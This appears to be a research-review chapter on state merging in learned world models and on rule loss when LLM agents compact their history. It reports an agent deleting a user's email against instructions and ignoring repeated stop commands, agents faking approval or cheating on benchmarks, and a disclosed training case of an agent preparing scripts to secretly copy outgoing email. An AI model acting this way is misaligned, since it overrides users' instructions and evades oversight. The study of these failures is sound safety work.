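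The robot that stepped out of a lift onto one of two similar floors provides a two-state example. The kitchen is open three days in four on one floor and one day in four on the other, and the floors are equally likely. A network learns to predict the robot's written log. Some contexts end with "The kitchen is", and the rest concern things that are the same on both floors. If the network merges the floors, its best forecast for "open" is 1/2, with an expected loss of 1 bit. If it keeps them apart, its expected loss is 0.811 bits. Merging therefore costs 0.189 bits each time the kitchen comes up:

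| Share of training contexts about the kitchen | Excess loss from merging the floors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 5% | 0.009 bits |
| 10% | 0.019 bits |
| 100% | 0.189 bits |

If the kitchen never appears in the log, training doesn't determine what a network that merges the floors will later predict about it. One network might always give "open" a probability of 3/4 and another 1/4, and both would be optimal on the training data.

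A network may also drop a distinction that has some use in training. Dalla Riva models a pressure towards simplicity by charging β for each bit of information that the grouping carries about the state. Splitting a group in two is then worthwhile only if

average divergence between the two parts > β × h(λ),

where λ is one part's share of the group's probability and h(λ) is the number of bits needed to say which part the state is in. For two equally likely floors, h is 1 bit. If β is 0.01, the network should keep the floors apart only if the kitchen comes up in more than 5.3% of contexts.

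A distinction involving a rare state has to matter in more contexts to be kept. If the robot visits the second floor only once in a hundred trips, merging the floors loses just 0.0078 bits per kitchen context, while h falls less sharply, to 0.081 bits. The kitchen then has to come up in more than 10% of contexts for the floors to stay separate. The penalty that sets this threshold is an assumption, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training applies it.

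The main theorem concerns the lowest loss a grouping allows, which actual training may not reach. It also defines a network's grouping by its outputs in training contexts, so it doesn't establish what the activations contain. A network that could merge two states without increasing its loss might still keep them apart. Dalla Riva also argues that no prompt can make a network with fixed weights distinguish two states if its outputs are the same for both in every context. This holds only if the prompt adds no evidence about the state. For example, telling the network which floor the robot is on may well change its answer.

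Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, the networks learned to predict computer code from a book on the programming language Lisp. The test was whether they found valid code more predictable than the same code with its brackets scrambled. The training data varied in how much of the code still had its brackets:

| Share of code with brackets in training | Advantage of valid over scrambled code |
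|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising, because those networks had never seen a bracket. In the second row, a small amount of bracketed code produced more than half of the full effect, although nobody labelled any code as valid or invalid.

In another test, networks trained on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, a text in an unknown script. They also disagreed more with each other. The theory predicts this, but so would almost any account of learning, because unfamiliar text is hard to predict for many reasons besides merged states.

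### Belief states inside transformers

In text, the state of the world is usually hidden, so a network can at best form a belief about it from the tokens so far. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small artificial processes and looked for such beliefs inside the networks. For these processes, they could calculate the exact belief an ideal observer would hold after every token.

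One process has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to a fixed rule for that token. Applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded the network's activations at every position in its input and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. Networks that reproduced it more accurately also predicted the next token better.

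For this process, each belief gives a different forecast of the next token, so a network that forecasts well has to distinguish between them. The theory doesn't require the network to arrange its representations of them so that a linear map can recover the triangle.

A second process is a stronger test. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. A transformer could ignore the first bit until then, because it can consult earlier tokens at every step. Shai and colleagues nevertheless found that the activations distinguished beliefs that gave the same forecast of the next token, although recovering those beliefs required combining several layers.

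Like the probes for truth discussed earlier, these linear maps show that information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves mostly changed to ones that were legal on the new board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board, or something closely tied to it, to make its predictions.

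Even a distinction that a network uses for prediction may not help it act. Kim says a common mistake in evaluating world models is to treat probes or good video prediction as evidence of planning, and recommends testing the network on control tasks.

### Different routes to the same place

A network's grouping can also be tested through its outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two tests based on the theory of finite-state machines. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. The first test detects networks that split a single state, and the second detects networks that merge different states.

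Checking only whether the next token is legal can miss both failures. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns. If the board were a thousand rows high, every column would be open for almost the whole game, so a network that picked columns at random would almost always make a legal move without keeping any record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. But they often treated two routes to the same junction as leading to different places, and failed to distinguish routes to different junctions. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it included nonexistent streets that would have had to pass over other streets.

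These errors mattered once a journey departed from the usual routes. For a network trained on shortest routes, randomly replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones cut the share of successful journeys from almost all to about two-thirds. Such detours affected a network trained on random walks through the city much less. Random training data also helped in Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games did much better on the two tests than one trained on championship games.

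The theory of task ecologies suggests an explanation. Good drivers and good players avoid most of the situations in which a wrong map or board would lead to a wrong prediction. Random walks and random games include those situations, so training on them penalises more of the mergers that would cause errors after a detour. Expert examples may therefore be poor training data for a network that must later recover from mistakes.

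### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network may also need to apply what it has learned to a task with different outputs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. If the network has organised its knowledge around a particular set of states, it should tend to treat two inputs alike when they share a state and differently when they don't.

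Researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational forces on planets, but its force predictions for other cases didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a meaningless one, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

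The network could still have succeeded at its original task. Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict their positions decades before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. Predicting positions requires the shape and timing of an orbit, and a network can represent those without representing force as a separate quantity.

The Othello results show more clearly which grouping the networks had learned. The networks were trained to predict legal moves, and they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues then gave them some examples of reconstructing the board, the networks often got the board wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same next moves as the true ones.

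This is compatible with Li and colleagues' success in reading the board from a network's activations, because the two methods measure different things. A probe trained on many labelled boards can find any distinction that is present in a usable form, even a faint one. Training on a few examples shows which distinctions the network relies on first. A network could therefore represent the whole board and still generalise mainly by which moves are legal.

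That tendency is harmless for predicting legal moves. But the player with more discs at the end wins Othello, and two boards can allow the same moves while differing in who has more discs. If a network that generalised by legal moves were trained on a few examples to predict which player has more discs, it would tend to give both boards the same score. To score them differently, it would need examples that separate such boards.

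## Agents that summarise their own history

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had begun deleting her email without permission (reproduced in Willison 2026). The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, running on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter summary, and by her account the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her screenshots show it running commands to trash old emails while she told it three times to stop. She then ran to the Mac mini to stop it.

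Other accounts differ on how much was deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, and attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. One command in her screenshots spared recent emails and those on a list to keep, which doesn't fit the claim that the whole inbox was deleted.

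The cause is also uncertain. Another user guessed that the agent had separate instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed some. And the loss of her first instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

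### Enough to continue, but not to continue as asked

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens. An agent's history contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the result of every tool it has used. When the history approaches the limit, the program that runs the agent has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary.

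The full history usually stays in storage, but summarising it afresh for every question would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep only the summary in context, and the next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has happened since.

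The networks in the previous section merged states as a result of training. An agent that summarises its history merges any two histories for which it would write the same summary. The summary can contain enough information to continue the task but not enough to obey a side constraint, which is a user's instruction about how the task may be done. For example, an agent can carry on working from the summary "Goal: clear out newsletters; 200 emails reviewed so far", but it can't tell from this whether the user wants the newsletters deleted at once or wants to approve the list first.

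Suppose half of the users whose histories produce that summary want to approve the list first. Deleting at once scores 1 if the user allows it and −10 if not, while asking first scores 0.9 either way. An agent with the full history averages 0.95. An agent with only the summary should always ask, which scores 0.9, so coarse-graining loses only 0.05. But if the agent assumes there is no rule because none appears in the summary, it will delete at once and average −4.5. With only the summary, asking is better as long as more than about one in 110 of these users wants to approve the list.

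### How often rules survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the agent summarised it and received a message such as "Keep going." The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued the task from each one five times.

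The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. Only 5 of the 20 summaries had kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of continuations where the summary had dropped the rule and in 8% where the summary had kept it.

Forgetting was only part of the problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 continuations when the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction. In one failure it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails, and restating the rule may not fully undo a change like that.

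In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as never sending messages on the user's behalf, and inserted them one at a time into the first message of a long history. They used 50 histories each from chat, tool use and web research. A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. A human checked 50 of the summaries and agreed with the model on all of them.

On average, 17% of the rules survived. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer histories, preserved about half of the rules, while the other methods preserved about 6%. Two of those methods, which keep the last few turns or delete less informative words instead of writing summaries, preserved almost no rules. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the setting and the prompt. Chat histories were the hardest, perhaps because each one joined about 128 separate conversations,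 with little sign that a rule from the first still mattered in the last. More rules survived when histories were shorter, up to about 90% in the tool-use setting with 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

To see whether agents obeyed the rules, the researchers asked questions with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. For six of the rules they also let the model respond freely and use tools. On those six, the percentages of responses that followed the rule were:

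| What the model had in view | Two-choice questions | Free responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43% | 28% |
| Full history with the rule | 66% | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49% | 32% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 97% | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never given the rule. But it also often broke the rule when it had the full history, so some of the problem comes from the length of the history. Placing the rule after a summary worked better than not compacting the history.

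Inserted rules can look out of place, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software change requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Models still chose the permitted option 80–86% of the time, compared with 93–98% when the researchers restated the constraint. The researchers could not measure how often the models would have chosen that option without ever seeing the constraint.

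### Steady scores and missing rules

This loss may not show up in benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three kinds of long task: replicating a machine-learning paper, rebuilding a program that the agent could run but whose source code it could not see, and improving a small language model by further training. They varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Scores barely changed for either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, both of which have context windows of about a million tokens.

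Early compaction did lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task. This older model, which has a smaller context window, scored about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 when it began at 160,000. The experiment covered a few tasks with two runs per setting, and the results for training language models varied too much to support a conclusion, so small effects could have been missed.

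In the program-rebuilding task, the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. These three rules appeared only in the first message, which the summary replaced. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for writing summaries included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The GPT models also summarised their history more often, so part of the rise in the average may come from their larger share of the later summaries.

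Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule against copying, although it needs the rule to do the task correctly. The cheating they observed began before the first compaction, so they did not find that lost rules caused it. An agent that was already breaking a rule may have had little reason to include it in a summary.

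They also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and found 269 constraints still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. The two figures measure different things, because many constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, which a summary of the work naturally includes. Summaries omitted only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

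### When the agent cannot look things up again

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, appear to contradict the finding that scores hold steady. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through and had a model summarise the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then had to finish the task from the summary. Its success rate averaged 56.7% across twelve summarising models, ranging from 46.0% to 68.5%.

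The two studies differ in how much the summary has to carry. In Salle and colleagues' tasks, the agent's work is in files, which it can read again after compaction. In the web searches that make up 79 of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the evidence exists mainly in the history. The coding tasks in their benchmark lie in between, and for these they also ran the agent with neither history nor summary. It started either from the files as they stood when the run stopped or from the original files:

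| Share of the run completed | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, saved files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| 50% | 43% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| 75% | 35% | 86% | 72% | 16% |

Success falls over the course of a search, as evidence accumulates that only the summary can preserve, but rises over the course of a coding task, as more of the work is in the files. Early in a coding task, the summary added nothing to what the agent could learn from the files. Later it raised success by about 14 points, probably because the files don't record which ideas the agent had already rejected.

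The 10% limit on length also matters, because many of Chen and colleagues' histories were already short. A quarter of the way through a coding task, the history averaged 2,300 tokens, so the summary could have only about 230. As a proportion, 10% is not unusually harsh. Wang and colleagues' summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the 100,000-token histories they replaced.

Chen and colleagues also limited agents after compaction to the number of actions the original run had needed to finish from that point. An agent that had forgotten which pages it had read could not make up for this by rereading them, whereas agents in Salle and colleagues' runs, which lasted for hours, could. Some agents might have exceeded the limit even with their full history, so compaction may not have caused every failure. In the failed runs the researchers examined, agents repeated finished work more often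 when the summary had left out something critical. Other summaries presented a guess as an established fact, and this was more common in runs that ended too early.

After compaction, the agent receives the original task word for word, so the benchmark does not test whether agents lose the rules stated in it. Such rules can be lost in Salle and colleagues' runs, but their scores don't measure that loss.

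### What a summary can guarantee

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how long a summary must be to answer a given set of later questions. They compare compaction to a problem in which Alice, like the summariser, knows the history and sends Bob a single message. Bob, like the model that reads the summary, must then use the message to answer a question that Alice did not know in advance. Any method for one problem also works for the other, with the same errors, so the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Computer scientists have already worked out this length for many kinds of question.

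Their main example is an agent that has listed all the outside packages a program uses. The user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with security flaws. Since the user could ask about any package, two different sets of packages must never have the same summary. If there are N packages out of U possible ones, the summary needs at least

N × log₂(U/N) bits.

For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, this is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the list itself. No summariser can use fewer bits if the agent has to be right every time and cannot consult the list again. Later compactions can't restore what the first one lost.

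The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will use its available space well. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into a conversation, told Claude Opus 4.8 that it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list, and then had it compact the conversation. In three trials it gave wrong answers 51%, 54% and 56% of the time, no better than guessing. Its summaries described the list in general terms. A Bloom filter, a data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time with the same number of bits. With the full list in view, the model was wrong only 2% of the time.

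Side constraints need far less space than a list of packages. If a user may have set any combination of 20 known rules, 20 bits are enough to record which ones apply. Even written out in full, a typical rule takes about a dozen words in a summary of several hundred. The theory therefore gives no reason why an agent should forget to wait for approval. A summariser can guarantee correct answers only to the questions it prepares for, so it has to prepare for questions such as "may I delete this?"

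### Sufficient for success

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) call a summary sufficient if the same agent succeeds about as often with it as with the full history, so they don't have to list the questions. In their experiments, the agent must reach at least 90% of its full-history success rate when using the summary. Among sufficient summaries, they prefer those with fewer tokens.

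They compare this criterion with two stricter ones. The strictest asks the agent to behave as it would with the full history. At each step, it measures the largest difference in the probability that the two versions of the agent give to any set of actions, averages this over the histories that the agent with the summary reaches, and adds up the steps. The middle criterion allows different behaviour but requires nearly equal success, so it would reject an improvement as well as a decline. Chittepu and colleagues limit only the decline. When each run either succeeds or fails,

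decline in success ≤ difference in success ≤ total difference in behaviour,

where the middle term ignores the sign. The second inequality holds because, as with the two sensors, we can match the two versions' choices so that they differ as rarely as possible. The chance that they ever part is then at most the total difference in behaviour, and unless they part, they both succeed or both fail. A looser criterion accepts every summary that a stricter one accepts, and perhaps shorter ones too, much as the looser groupings of pump states could merge more.

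A short computer program stores the summary as its memory and updates it after every step, using the previous memory, the last action and the new observation. The researchers looked for good programs with a genetic search, in which a language model alters one program or combines two, and the agent tries out the result. If the new program fails, a second model compares the run with one that used the full history and suggests what information is missing. The first model then has up to three chances to repair the program. The search was necessary because the first program met the criterion in only two of the ten types of task.

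When the task is to place an object in a room, the programs' memory records where the agent is, which places it has searched, where the object is, whether the agent is holding it and what stage the task has reached. The programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a set of simple experiments. Some tasks allowed little reduction, and in one the memory was 5% larger than the history. Over three evaluations, the average success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the memory than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 5.3 higher. This rules out a large average loss on these tasks, but a small one is still possible.

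This definition measures only what affects success. Suppose the user says halfway through the task, "leave the bedroom drawer shut". An agent that opens the drawer and then puts the object in the right place still succeeds. Keeping the instruction in memory wouldn't make success more likely, and the preference for fewer tokens favours dropping it. The experiments wouldn't reveal this kind of problem, because the agent always receives the task instructions separately from the memory.

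The strictest criterion would have limited the summary's effect on whether the agent opens the drawer, because the proof that limits the difference in success applies equally to any other event in a run. If the total difference in behaviour is at most 0.05, the summary can raise the chance that the agent opens the drawer by at most 0.05. Chittepu and colleagues consider only success, which allows shorter summaries but removes this limit on other events. A designer could restore the limit for a particular rule by counting any run that breaks the rule as a failure, but would have to know the rule before the search began, just as the pump's tester had to think of the oil leak before merging the cracks.

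### Keeping rules apart from the summary

Users give many of their rules after the work has started, so Wang and colleagues store these rules separately from the summary. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. After every compaction, the program that runs the agent attaches the list to the end of the summary, so later compactions can't remove anything from the list.

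The separate list kept 90–95% of the inserted rules, depending on the setting. In the two-choice questions, models followed the rule 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. This was within 2.2 percentage points of the rate when the researchers attached the correct rule themselves. Asking the summariser to preserve every rule worked much less well. In the chat setting, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, compared with 90% for the list.

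These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The inserted rules normally began with "For the rest of this session", and the small model looks for this kind of lasting instruction, but users often leave it unclear how long a rule should apply. The share of rules kept also doesn't measure how often the list includes something the user never meant as a rule. The procedure adds new rules without removing old ones, so an instruction to wait might stay on the list after the user had approved the deletions.

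An agent can also go wrong with its instructions intact. In *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. During training, an agent was writing a health and fitness document when it compacted its history. The summary was accurate, yet the agent began looking for an unrelated script about vehicle costs. When it couldn't find one, it prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. OpenAI's monitoring caught this, and the scripts never ran.

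A designer can rely less on the model's memory for rules about particular actions. In Wang and colleagues' inbox, the delete tool needed no separate approval. If it had required the user's consent, it would have blocked the deletions in all 30 continuations, and also in the 13 where the agent had just read the rule again. A rule such as preferring primary sources is harder to build into a tool, so it still has to remain in the text the model reads.
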